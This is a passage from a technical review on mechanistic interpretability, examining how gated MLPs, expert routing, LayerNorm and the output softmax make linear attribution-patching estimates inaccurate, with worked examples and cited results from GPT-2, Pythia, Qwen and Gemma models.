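$$u = \hat{x} W_{\mathrm{gate}}, \qquad v = \hat{x} W_{\mathrm{in}}, \qquad \mathrm{output} = \big(g(u) \odot v\big)\,W_{\mathrm{out}}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the normalised residual stream. The design is called SwiGLU when $g$ is SiLU and GeGLU when $g$ is GELU. Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 use SwiGLU, and Gemma 2 uses GeGLU.

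When $u$ is strongly negative, $g(u)$ is near zero, so the output is near zero and changing $v$ has little effect. When $u$ is large and positive, $g(u)$ is close to $u$, so the output is close to $uv$. An ordinary GELU neuron is almost linear in this region, but a gated neuron multiplies two functions of the input, which adds an interaction term like the one between attention weights and values.

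Suppose a patch to the residual stream moves $u$ from −3 to 2 and $v$ from 1 to 3 in a SwiGLU neuron.

| Part of the change | Size |
|---|---|
| New gate, old $v$ | 1.90 |
| Old gate, new $v$ | −0.28 |
| Interaction term | 3.81 |
| True change | 5.43 |
| Linear estimate | −0.73 |

Correcting only for SiLU's curvature would raise the estimate to 1.62, still less than a third of the true change. The rest arises only when both values change together.

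The choice of what to patch also matters more than in an ordinary MLP. Copying only $u$ from the source run leaves $v$ at its base value, so a researcher has to copy both to get the same result as copying the neuron's output. For the linear estimate, it is again better to patch the product $g(u)v$, which exactly includes both the nonlinearity of $g$ and the interaction between $u$ and $v$.

Zhang and Wang tested three families of gated models but measured individual neurons only in models with ordinary GELU layers. For patches to the output of a whole MLP layer in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median error was 45.6%, and the second-order correction reduced it to 15.7%. These errors exclude any from the patched layer's own gates, because the patch is applied after them. Gates in later layers may contribute, and so may the size of the patch. Patches to the whole residual stream in GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M,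 which have no gates, gave similar errors of 42% and 45%.

Their results for attention heads provide a better comparison, because the patches are smaller and the effects still pass through later MLP layers.

| Model | MLP type | Median error, linear | Error removed by correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | GELU | 4.1% | 72% |
| GPT-2 small | GELU | 5.1% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | SwiGLU | 5.4% | 90% |
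| Gemma-2-2B | GeGLU | 7.4% | 90% |

The errors are slightly larger in the gated models, and the correction removes more of them. The multiplication in gated models could explain both differences, since it adds error to a linear estimate but not to a second-order one. But the models also differ in size, training data and attention design, and Zhang and Wang don't present the comparison as a controlled test of architecture. At most, the figures suggest that linear estimates remain usable for small patches in gated models.

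### Expert routing

Some large models replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller MLPs, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. These are called mixture-of-experts models, and models that use the whole MLP for every token are called dense. A router multiplies the token's residual stream by a learned matrix to get one score per expert. In a common version, the layer selects the $k$ highest-scoring experts, applies a softmax to their scores, and sums their outputs using the resulting weights.

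The selection makes the layer discontinuous. Suppose a layer picks two of three experts, whose outputs are 0, 1 and −1.

| Router scores | Selected experts | Weights | Layer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.99 | first and second | 0.731, 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 2, 1, 1.01 | first and third | 0.729, 0.271 | −0.271 |

Raising the third expert's score by 0.02 changes the output by −0.54. The derivative with respect to that score is exactly zero in the first row, because an expert the router hasn't selected has no effect on the output. The second derivative is also zero, so a second-order correction would be zero too.

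Here even an arbitrarily small change can cause a jump if the scores are close enough, whereas the error from saturation in GELU or the softmax shrinks to zero as the step does. ReLU is a milder case because only its slope jumps at zero, not its output.

As long as the same experts stay selected, the layer behaves like a dense one. The experts and the softmax over their scores are smooth, so the usual linear approximation applies. The safe step size therefore depends on the gap between the lowest selected score and the highest unselected score.

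For a patch to the residual stream just before such a layer, a researcher can check whether the selection changes by applying the router to the patched vector, which takes one small matrix multiplication. A patch further back is harder to check because it can change the selection in every later layer, and finding out exactly where requires the forward pass that attribution patching is supposed to avoid.

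As with ReLU, Zhang and Wang's error bounds don't cover a switch of experts. They tested only dense models, so their measured error rates don't include this kind of failure either.

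## LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Normalisation divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before every block and before the unembedding, so anything a component adds to the stream also rescales the contribution of everything else in it. A linear estimate of this effect is accurate for a small addition but inaccurate for a patch that replaces most of the stream.

### The two formulas

Written out, the two kinds of normalisation are:

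$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} \odot \gamma + \beta, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k (x_k - \mu)^2}$$

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\rho} \odot \gamma, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k x_k^2}$$

Implementations add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero, which we can ignore here.

The gain $\gamma$ and the bias $\beta$ don't depend on the input, so they can become part of the next layer's weights. If that layer multiplies by $W$ and adds $b$, then with $\hat{x} = (x-\mu)/\sigma$ as a row,

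$$\mathrm{LN}(x)\,W + b = \hat{x}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big) + \big(\beta W + b\big)$$

Centring can also be folded into the weights of earlier layers. Subtracting the mean from everything the embedding, attention heads and MLP layers add to the residual stream keeps the stream's mean at zero. The model's output stays the same, because each later LayerNorm would have subtracted the mean anyway. That leaves only the division by the normalisation scale, so LayerNorm becomes equivalent to RMSNorm, as Heimersheim (2024) points out in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*.

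### The derivative of normalisation

Take $x$ as a column from here on, and let $P = I - \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top/d$ be the matrix that subtracts the mean. Then $\hat{x} = Px/\sigma$, and its length is always $\sqrt{d}$. A small change $\delta$ to the stream affects both the numerator and the scale. Since $\sigma^2 = \lVert Px \rVert^2/d$, the scale changes by

$$d\sigma = \frac{\hat{x}^\top \delta}{d}$$

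The quotient rule then gives the change in the output:

$$d\hat{x} = \frac{P\delta}{\sigma} - \frac{Px}{\sigma^2}\,d\sigma = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(P\delta - \hat{x}\,\frac{\hat{x}^\top\delta}{d}\Big)$$

The matrix of slopes is therefore

$$J = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(I - \frac{\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}{d} - \frac{\hat{x}\hat{x}^\top}{d}\Big)$$

The middle term removes the mean of $\delta$, and the last term removes the part of $\delta$ parallel to the centred stream. The rest of $\delta$, which spans 766 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 small, passes through divided by $\sigma$. RMSNorm has no middle term and uses $\rho$ in place of $\sigma$.

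In two dimensions, normalisation projects a point onto a circle, so the projection moves when the point moves sideways but not when it moves directly outwards. The slope parallel to the stream is therefore zero. Because the output depends only on the stream's direction, this is also correct for large steps, unless a step carries the stream through zero and reverses it. A softmax or GELU can also be locally flat, but a larger step in the same direction can change its output.

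The errors come from steps with a component perpendicular to the stream. In the two cases below, the stream has mean zero and the metric is a readout $w \cdot \hat{x}$, a fixed weighted sum of the normalised entries. A logit difference after the last layer has this form, apart from a constant.

### Adding something at right angles to the stream

Suppose a patch adds a vector at right angles to the stream, with $r$ times the stream's length. By Pythagoras, the stream's length grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+r^2}$, so normalisation multiplies both the original stream and the added vector by an extra factor of $1/\sqrt{1+r^2}$. The linear estimate leaves out this shrinkage because the scale doesn't change to first order in $r$.

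The table applies this to a base readout of 3 and a patch that would add 0.5 to it at the base-run scale.

| Relative size $r$ | Shrinkage | True change in readout | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 4% | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 29% | −0.53 | 0.50 |

The linear estimate has the wrong sign in the last row because the patch shrinks the existing readout by more than it adds. Most of the error comes from the existing readout. With a base readout of 0, the estimate for $r = 0.5$ would be only 12% too high.

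For single components, $r$ is usually small. GPT-2 small adds the outputs of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers to the stream. If all 156 outputs had equal lengths and were orthogonal, each would have an $r$ of about 0.08 relative to the rest, and the shrinkage would be 0.3%. Real outputs vary in length, and the stream contains fewer outputs early in the network, so $r$ can be much larger there. Nanda similarly argues that normalisation matters little for small patches, because two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal unless something correlates them.

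### Replacing the whole stream

Now suppose a patch replaces the whole stream $x$ with $x'$, which has the same length but points in a direction at an angle $\theta$ to it. The scale is the same before and after, so the true effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{w \cdot x' - w \cdot x}{\sigma}$$

For the linear estimate, we remove the part of the step $x' - x$ that is parallel to $x$. The parallel part of $x'$ is $\cos\theta\, x$, so what remains is $x' - \cos\theta\, x$, and the estimate is

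$$\hat\Delta = \frac{w \cdot x' - \cos\theta\,(w \cdot x)}{\sigma}$$

The two differ by $(1 - \cos\theta)$ times the base readout, because the estimate includes the source stream's readout in full but subtracts only a fraction of the base stream's.

| Angle | Estimate, readout from −3 to 3 (true change 6) | Estimate, readout 3 in both runs (true change 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 5.90 | 0.10 |
| 30° | 5.60 | 0.40 |
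| 60° | 4.50 | 1.50 |
| 90° | 3.00 | 3.00 |

At 90°, the estimate is 3 whether the patch reverses the answer or leaves it unchanged. We can compute a second estimate with the base and source runs swapped, reverse its sign, and average it with the first. This average equals the true change multiplied by $(1+\cos\theta)/2$, so it is correctly zero in the last column, but it doesn't improve the estimates in the middle column.

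Nanda expected linear estimates for the residual stream to be nearly perfect close to the final layer, where the remaining path to the logits is short. They were poor, and he concluded that "LayerNorm completely breaks things". The derivation shows how LayerNorm can cause such errors, since a single normalisation step can remove half of an effect. How much of the actual error it causes depends on the angle between the two streams and on the other steps.

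### Freezing the scale

A common remedy is to freeze the scale, which means treating $\sigma$ as a constant at its base-run value. Normalisation is then linear in the stream, and its slope in every direction (after centring) is $1/\sigma$. In code, this means blocking the gradient through $\sigma$ during the backward pass. The estimate with a frozen scale is

$$\hat\Delta_{\mathrm{frozen}} = \frac{w \cdot x' - w \cdot x}{\sigma}$$

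which is exact when both streams have the same length. Otherwise, if $\sigma'$ is the true scale after the patch, the error is $w \cdot x'\,(1/\sigma - 1/\sigma')$. For example, if the patched stream is 10% longer than the base stream and its true readout is 3, the estimate is too high by 0.3.

| Change to the stream | Ordinary linear estimate | Estimate with a frozen scale |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, same direction | Exact (no effect) | Wrong (readout grows) |
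| Same length, new direction | Wrong by $(1-\cos\theta)$ times the base readout | Exact |
| Small orthogonal addition | Nearly exact | Nearly exact |
| Large orthogonal addition | Ignores the shrinkage | Ignores the shrinkage |

Neither estimate is better in general. Freezing the scale is a good choice when a patch changes what the stream contains without changing its length much. Heimersheim cites earlier observations that the standard deviation varies little between forward passes, except at the first token and at end-of-text markers, where it is much larger. Two prompts of the same form should therefore have similar scales at the same position, so freezing is reasonable when patching the whole stream between them.

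Nanda considers freezing the scale principled if the model doesn't use normalisation as part of its computation, and "pretty broken" if it does. An estimate made with the scale frozen leaves out any effect that works by changing the scale.

Researchers can also freeze the scale in the forward pass by using the stored base-run values in the patched run. This changes the experiment, which now measures what the patch would do if the scale couldn't change. Comparing the result with that of the ordinary patch shows how much of the effect depends on the scale changing.

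### Feature directions

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) argue that LayerNorm hardly matters for finding a direction in the residual stream. Their method, observable propagation, starts with a weighted sum of logits, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". It then works backwards through the weights to find the direction in an earlier layer that determines this sum. The method replaces each nonlinear step with its gradient and holds attention weights constant.

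When the method reaches a LayerNorm, it multiplies the direction $n$ by the matrix $J$. Apart from the factor $1/\sigma$, this removes two components of $n$, one along $\mathbf{1}$ and one along the centred stream. Removing a component tilts a vector by an angle whose sine is the cosine similarity between the vector and the removed direction. For a random vector in $d$ dimensions, that similarity is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Dunefsky and Cohan prove that if $n$ is random with normally distributed entries and $d \ge 8$, the expected total tilt is less than

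$$2\arccos\sqrt{1 - \frac{1}{d-1}}$$

The paper gives this bound as about 0.0442 radians, or 2.5°, for its experiments. It states a width of 512, for which the formula gives 0.0885, but 0.0442 is correct for 2,048, the width of the GPT-Neo-1.3B model used in the experiments. For RMSNorm, the bound is about half as large because there is no centring.

Real feature directions aren't random, so they also compared directions computed with and without LayerNorm on three tasks:

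| Task | Cosine similarity | Angle in radians |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting "she" or "he" | 0.9978 | 0.066 |
| Telling C code from Python | 0.9994 | 0.036 |
| Predicting a politician's party | 0.9990 | 0.045 |

They suggest that the pronoun direction tilts more because its path passes through several LayerNorms. The gain $\gamma$ could also turn a direction if its entries differed widely, but they found that the entries were nearly equal. LayerNorm does affect the direction's length, because the gradient is inversely proportional to the length of the stream, which varies widely between layers.

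This result is consistent with the large errors for whole-stream patches. If $w$ has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.066 with the stream, removing the parallel component tilts $w$ by less than 4°. But in a model of width 2,048, the normalised stream has a length of about 45, so the base readout is $0.066 \times 45 \approx 3$. If a patch replaces this stream with one at right angles to it that has a readout of −3, the linear estimate misses half the change, because the removed component produces the whole base readout despite being a small part of $w$. Ignoring LayerNorm is therefore safe for finding a direction, but not for predicting the effect of overwriting the stream.

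### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If a network could work without normalisation, researchers could study a model in which this step is exactly linear. Heimersheim tried to convert GPT-2 small into such a network by replacing $\sigma$ with a constant, its average over a few prompts. Replacing it at every LayerNorm at once broke the model, and further training couldn't repair it. This isn't evidence against freezing the scale in a linear estimate, because there each position keeps its own $\sigma$ from the base run, which leaves the base run's output unchanged.

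Replacing one LayerNorm at a time worked, with training in between to let the model adjust. This took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The model's loss on web text (the average negative log probability of the correct next token) was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorms.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, a team that includes Heimersheim, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They worked in a fixed order:

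1. Train the model briefly with all its LayerNorms in place.
2. Replace the LayerNorm before each MLP block, one layer at a time.
3. Do the same for the queries and keys in each layer, and then for the values. These normally share one LayerNorm, but treating them separately made training more stable.
4. Replace the final LayerNorm before the unembedding, and continue training.

In GPT-2 small, they replaced one LayerNorm every two or three training steps and had removed them all by step 104 of 300. Each step used about half a million tokens. They also added a penalty for differences in standard deviation between positions, because an early version without it didn't scale to the larger models.

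They compared each result with the original model and with a control that had the same amount of extra training but kept its LayerNorms.

| Model | Web text loss, original | Control | Without LayerNorm | Gap to control | Gap to best model on other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.086 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
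| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

A gap of 0.067 means the probability of the correct token is about 6% lower on average. Longer training didn't close the gap. The last column uses The Pile, a large and varied text collection, excluding sequences with characters that never occur in the web text used for training.

On the unfiltered collection, the average loss of the converted GPT-2 XL rose to 130, although its median loss stayed close to the original's. Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the increase, with losses in the hundreds of thousands or more on some tokens. The original model's normalised stream has a fixed length, which limits how large its logits can become. The converted model has no such limit, which probably explains how a few unfamiliar characters could raise the average so much.

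Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. Their results show that a GPT-2 model can easily learn to work without it, but not that the original model makes no use of it, because training may have moved its function elsewhere. The model's internals did change in GPT-2 Medium, where the first token's residual stream grows to a length of about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stays between roughly 300 and 500 without it. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention also fell, from 55% to 45%.

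### Direct logit attribution

The clearest benefit of removing LayerNorm is for direct logit attribution, which splits a logit into contributions from individual components. The final residual stream is the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of all heads and MLP layers, so with the final scale frozen, each logit is a sum too. For a component with output $c$ and a readout $w$ for one logit, its share is

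$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{w \cdot c}{\sigma}$$

The shares add up to the logit, apart from a constant. Each share covers only the component's direct path to the output, not its effects through later layers.

The true direct effect is the change in the logit when we subtract $c$ from the final stream $x$ and normalise again. If $\sigma'$ is the scale without the component, this is

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{w \cdot c}{\sigma} + w \cdot (x - c)\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\Big)$$

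The last term is the error in direct logit attribution. It arises because removing the component changes how normalisation scales the rest of the residual stream.

Baroni and colleagues measured both quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. They divided the average absolute error by the average size of the true direct effect.

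| Version of GPT-2 small | Error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Control | 58% | 39–75% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0% | 0–0% |

The zero error follows from the formulas, because $\sigma$ and $\sigma'$ are the same constant in the converted model. The 49% error is more informative, since freezing the scales is standard practice, but part of it may come from using a single logit. Suppose a head contributes 0.1 to a logit and the rest of the stream contributes 15. A 0.5% change in the scale then changes the rest's contribution by 0.075, which is three quarters of the head's. The error is probably smaller for a logit difference, such as the one in the John and Mary task, because the two logits shrink or grow together and much of the change cancels.

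### Rescaling after an ablation

The same error term contributes to self-repair, in which the rest of a network offsets part of the effect of removing a component. Removing a component usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation scales up what is left.

Suppose the final readout is 3, with 1 from a head and 2 from everything else, and the head's output is half as long as the rest and at right angles to it. If the normalisation scale were frozen, removing the head would lower the readout to 2. In the real network, the scale that divides the readout also falls by a factor of 1.118, so the readout is 2.236. Normalisation therefore offsets 24% of the loss, even though no later component has changed its output.

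Rescaling can also add to the damage. If the rest of the stream contributes −2 instead, rescaling makes it −2.236. The effect also depends on the type of intervention, since overwriting the head's output with a different output that has the same length and is also at right angles to the rest of the stream leaves the scale unchanged. The 49% error doesn't measure this kind of repair, because it counts differences in either direction. Backup heads are a separate source of self-repair.

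### Attribution patching without LayerNorm

Baroni and colleagues also used the converted GPT-2 small to test Nanda's explanation for the poor estimates. If LayerNorm is the main cause, attribution patching should work much better without it. They patched the residual stream before each block on 480 prompts from the John and Mary task, with varying names, places and objects. Each prompt had counterparts with the names in every possible order. They used a normalised logit difference as the metric.

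For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all positions and subtracted the converted model's total from the control's. A positive difference would mean removing LayerNorm reduced the errors. The average difference across layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement. They conclude that the errors probably come from the network's other nonlinear steps.

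This is good evidence that LayerNorm isn't the main obstacle in this setting, but it leaves much of Nanda's claim standing:

- **Model:** The patching test covers only GPT-2 small, although the team removed LayerNorm from all four sizes.
- **Training:** The converted model has different weights. Its attention and MLP layers may have become more nonlinear to make up for the missing normalisation, which would hide a real gain.
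- **Site:** Even the last patch passes through a whole attention block and MLP block before the output. A patch after the last block would have only the final LayerNorm ahead of it, and there the linear estimate would become exact once that LayerNorm was gone.
- **Task:** The prompts in each pair are almost identical. If their streams point in similar directions at most positions, the $(1-\cos\theta)$ error is small to begin with.

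Errors from different steps can also offset one another, so removing one source may not reduce the total error. A cleaner test would compare ordinary and frozen-scale estimates in the original model, because freezing the scale changes the gradient but not the weights.

### Confidence neurons

The strongest evidence that language models use the division by $\sigma$ comes from a small group of neurons in the last MLP layer. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) calls them entropy neurons, and other papers call them confidence neurons. They have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training normally penalises large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

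The outputs of confidence neurons lie almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. An active confidence neuron increases the norm of the residual stream while adding almost nothing directly to any logit, so the final LayerNorm divides everything else by a larger number. The logits move closer together and the output distribution becomes flatter, but the most likely token usually stays the same.

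A linear estimate can completely miss a neuron's effect through normalization. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 1 and would give a readout of 3 on its own. The neuron adds a vector of length $s$ at right angles to the rest of the stream, and this vector contributes nothing directly to the readout. After normalization, the readout is $3/\sqrt{1+s^2}$.

| Change in $s$ | True change in readout | Linear estimate | With a frozen scale |
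|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 0.5 | −0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 → 0 | +0.32 | +0.54 | 0 |

When the neuron is off in the base run, its output is at right angles to the stream, so the slope is zero. When it is on, the stream already contains its direction, so the slope is nonzero and the estimate is 1.7 times too large. Freezing the scale makes the estimate zero in both cases, which is why direct logit attribution misses these neurons.

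Stolfo and colleagues tested the mechanism by setting a neuron's activation to its average value, once letting the final scale change and once keeping it frozen. They compared six confidence neurons with 100 random neurons from the same layer of GPT-2 small on 25,600 tokens of web text. Freezing the scale did not significantly affect the change in loss for the random neurons, but it removed a substantial part of the effect for the confidence neurons, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in models of up to 7 billion parameters, including Llama 2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

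Baroni and colleagues repeated the ablations in their converted models. In the original GPT-2 Medium, ablating the top three confidence neurons together lowered the output entropy (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by more than 3%, but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same neurons still had large weights in the same directions, but ablating them had no measurable effect. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the top three neurons moved the model's confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models.

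GPT-2 uses the nonlinearity mainly to adjust the confidence of its predictions. Freezing the final scale is probably a minor approximation for a metric that compares two tokens' logits. It is harder to justify when the metric is a probability, a loss or an entropy, because these depend directly on how far apart the logits are.

The converted models are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. The disabled neurons don't fully account for this. In GPT-2 small, ablating the top three of these neurons in the control lowered its entropy to match the converted model's, but their losses still differed by about 0.06. Baroni and colleagues suggest that without normalisation, the attention and MLP layers must handle more variable inputs, which may make them worse at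 representing uncertainty.

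## The output softmax and the choice of metric

The output softmax is the last of the five nonlinear steps, and the only one a researcher can leave out without changing the network. No later layer uses the probabilities it produces, so a researcher can compute the metric directly from the logits. The choice of metric therefore determines whether a linear estimate has to approximate the softmax.

### The slopes of three metrics

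Write $y_k$ for the logit of token $k$, $p_k$ for its probability and $t$ for the correct next token. The log probability of the correct token is

$$\log p_t = y_t - \log \sum_r e^{y_r}$$

The sum is the same for every token, so it cancels when we subtract the log probability of a second token $c$:

$$\log p_t - \log p_c = y_t - y_c$$

A logit difference therefore equals the difference in log probabilities. It is exactly linear in the logits but not in the final residual stream, because the last LayerNorm comes between the two.

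| Metric | Slope in $y_t$ | Slope in another logit $y_k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, $y_t - y_c$ | $1$ | $-1$ for $c$, $0$ for the rest |
| Log probability, $\log p_t$ | $1 - p_t$ | $-p_k$ |
| Probability, $p_t$ | $p_t(1 - p_t)$ | $-p_t\,p_k$ |

As Nanda describes it, log probability is linear in the logit when the logit is very negative, and levels off towards zero when the logit is large and positive. Probability flattens at both ends, as an attention weight does.

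Suppose the correct token has a single serious competitor, and a patch changes the gap between their logits by 8.

| Metric | Gap from +6 to −2: true change | Linear estimate | Gap from −6 to +2: true change | Linear estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | −8.00 | −8.00 | +8.00 | +8.00 |
| Log probability | −2.12 | −0.02 | +5.88 | +7.98 |
| Probability | −0.88 | −0.02 | +0.88 | +0.02 |

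At a gap of +6, the correct token has a probability of 99.8% and the log probability has a slope of only 0.0025, so the linear estimate is about 107 times too small. When the base run gets the answer wrong instead, the slope starts near 1 and the estimate is 36% too high, so log probability suits attribution patching better in this direction. With probability as the metric, the estimate is about 45 times too small in both directions.

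### Why a ranking suffers less

A saturated metric distorts the sizes of the estimates more than their order. If a metric $f(p_t)$ depends only on the correct token's probability, then by the chain rule, the estimate for each component is $f'(p_t)$ times its estimated effect on $p_t$. On a single prompt pair, $f'(p_t)$ is the same for every component, so probability and log probability rank the components identically.

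The log odds of the correct token give the same ranking too:

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1 - p_t} = y_t - \log \sum_{k \ne t} e^{y_k}$$

The log odds have a slope of 1 in $y_t$ however confident the model is, and computing them doesn't require choosing a second token for comparison. They are still nonlinear in the other tokens' logits. For example, if there are only two other tokens and one's logit falls from 3 to −5 while the other's stays at 0, the log odds rise by 3.04 with $y_t$ fixed, but the linear estimate from the starting point is 7.62.

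When we rank effects by absolute size, the true effects don't always have the same order as the linear estimates. Starting from a gap of 2, raising it by 3 increases the log probability by 0.12, while lowering it by 3 reduces the log probability by 1.19. The linear estimate is a change of 0.36 in either direction. A component that supports the correct answer and one that opposes it can therefore have estimates of equal size even though the true effect of one is about ten times as large.

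Kramár and colleagues mainly used negative log probability as their metric. They point out that the logit difference is linear in the final logits and so might favour attribution patching. To see how much the metric matters, they repeated the comparison of true and estimated ranks on the name prompts in Pythia-12B with three metrics, including the logit difference and log odds. They concluded that the method is not sensitive to the metric.

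Part of that agreement follows from the chain rule. Kramár and colleagues also suggest that two names hold nearly all the probability in the name prompts, which would make the logit difference close to the log odds. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence about prompts with many plausible answers, and it doesn't cover the sizes of the effects.

Averaging over prompts weakens the guarantee, because $f'(p_t)$ differs from one prompt to the next. If the metric is log probability, its slope in the correct token's logit is 0.001 on a prompt where the model gives that token a probability of 99.9%, and 0.5 where the model gives it 50%. The same small change in the logit therefore affects the metric 500 times as much on the second prompt, whereas it affects a logit difference equally on both.

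### Choosing the second token

The logit difference has a drawback too, because the researcher must name a second token and ignore all the others. Kramár and colleagues give this as a reason against using it. In their source prompt, Ashley gives the drink, so either Michael or Jessica could complete the sentence, but using the logit difference would mean treating Michael as the correct answer for that prompt.

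Ignoring the other tokens can also be an advantage. Nanda prefers the logit difference for the John and Mary task partly because some of the network's computation only establishes that the next word should be a name. That computation should raise both names' logits equally, so the subtraction removes its effect. But the metric would not show how the model decides to output a name at all, or whether a patch raises some third word above both names.

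Log probability can also mislead because it depends on every token's logit. Nanda imagines a model whose logit for "Rome" is 100 while all others are 0. If a patch lowers the "Rome" logit to 0, the log probability of "Paris" rises from −100 to about −10.8 in a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even though the patch has only removed the old answer and left the "Paris" logit unchanged.

The logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" has the same problem here, since it rises from −100 to 0. Nanda suggests comparing "Paris" with "Berlin" instead. That difference stays at 0 unless the patch supplies information that favours Paris over another city. The second token therefore determines whether the metric distinguishes a patch that supplies the new answer from one that only erases the old one.

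The logit difference can also mislead when prompt pairs are symmetric. If it is $-x$ in the base run and $x$ in the source run, setting every logit to zero moves it halfway from the base value to the source value. A patch that appears to recover 50% of the answer may therefore only have removed the base run's preference. An accurate linear estimate would be just as misleading, because it estimates the same quantity.

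*Whose Effect Is It?* divides each effect on the logit difference by the change from replacing the whole prompt, and cites earlier work by Zhang and Nanda and by Heimersheim and Nanda that uses the same unit. Dividing by a constant makes effects easier to compare across tasks and keeps the metric linear in the logits.

Many studies also report how often a patch gives the source answer the higher logit. This count depends only on the sign of the same logit difference, so its slope is zero except where the sign changes. That makes it useless for attribution patching, though it is easy to interpret after a real patch.

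### KL divergence has no slope at the base run

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence avoids the choice of a second token by comparing whole distributions. If $p$ is the base run's output distribution and $q$ is the distribution after a patch, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

With the base distribution $p$ held fixed, the slope of the KL divergence with respect to the patched logit of token $k$ is $q_k - p_k$, where $q$ is the patched distribution. Before any patch, $q$ equals $p$, so every slope is zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* reaches the same result without computing the derivative. KL divergence is never negative and equals zero in the unmodified run, so that run is a minimum and the slope there is zero.

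The first-order estimate is then zero for every component, so it gives no ranking. This is worse than the saturation of log probability, which shrinks all the estimates on a prompt but preserves their order.

The first term that survives is the curvature term. If a patch changes the logits by $\varepsilon_k$, and $\bar\varepsilon = \sum_k p_k \varepsilon_k$ is their average change, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_k p_k\,(\varepsilon_k - \bar\varepsilon)^2$$

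The curvature term in the divergence is half the variance of the logit changes under the base distribution. For two equally likely tokens, a change of 1 in their logit gap gives a true divergence of 0.120, compared with 0.125 from the curvature term and 0 from the linear estimate.

The problem matters in practice because Conmy and colleagues recommended KL divergence for automated circuit discovery, the search for the few components and connections that carry out a task. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* uses task-specific metrics instead because of this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) gives the same explanation and names logit difference and probability difference as examples.

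Hanna and colleagues (2024) kept KL divergence but changed where they take the gradient. According to *Beyond Patching* (2026), they use integrated gradients, which averages slopes at several points between the base and source values. Away from the base run, the slope of the divergence is no longer zero. *Beyond Patching* adds that researchers usually judge a finished circuit by its KL divergence from the full model, so attribution and evaluation then use the same metric.

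Hanna and colleagues also tried a version that needs less compute because it uses only the clean and corrupted runs. According to *SAGE*, it performs about as well when the two prompts differ in small, specific ways. The example with two equally likely tokens shows why two points can be enough. The slope is 0 before the patch and 0.231 after it, and averaging the two slopes gives a predicted divergence of 0.116, close to the true 0.120.

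Using too few points can change the results. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) measures the KL divergence between a model with a trained add-on at full strength and the same model with the add-on scaled down. One of its main results, a difference in similarity between sets of attributions, was 0.06 with one point, and the confidence interval included zero. With four to seven points, the difference was between 0.26 and 0.31, and every interval excluded zero.

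### Average loss in a trained model

Training minimises the average loss, so a trained model might have a similar flat spot, and McCann (2026) argues in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that it does. McCann trained a two-layer transformer with about 104,000 parameters on sequences of brackets, using five random seeds. The model had to output the type of each token, the nesting depth and whether the sequence was still valid.

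For ten components of each model, McCann replaced the component's output with its mean and measured the increase in loss. Attribution patching predicted these increases poorly, with correlations of −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59 between predicted and measured effects. According to McCann, the gradient is small and mostly noise near a minimum of the loss, so the higher-order terms dominate.

This explanation has a gap. Training brings the slopes with respect to the parameters close to zero, but attribution patching uses the slopes with respect to activations, which can still be large on any one token. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 4%, for example, raising that word's logit could lower the loss on it a good deal.

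However, some sums of the activation slopes do have to vanish. Suppose a component's output at token $i$ is $h_i = u_i W + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned, and let $g_i$ be the slope of the average loss $L$ with respect to $h_i$. The slopes with respect to the parameters are sums over tokens:

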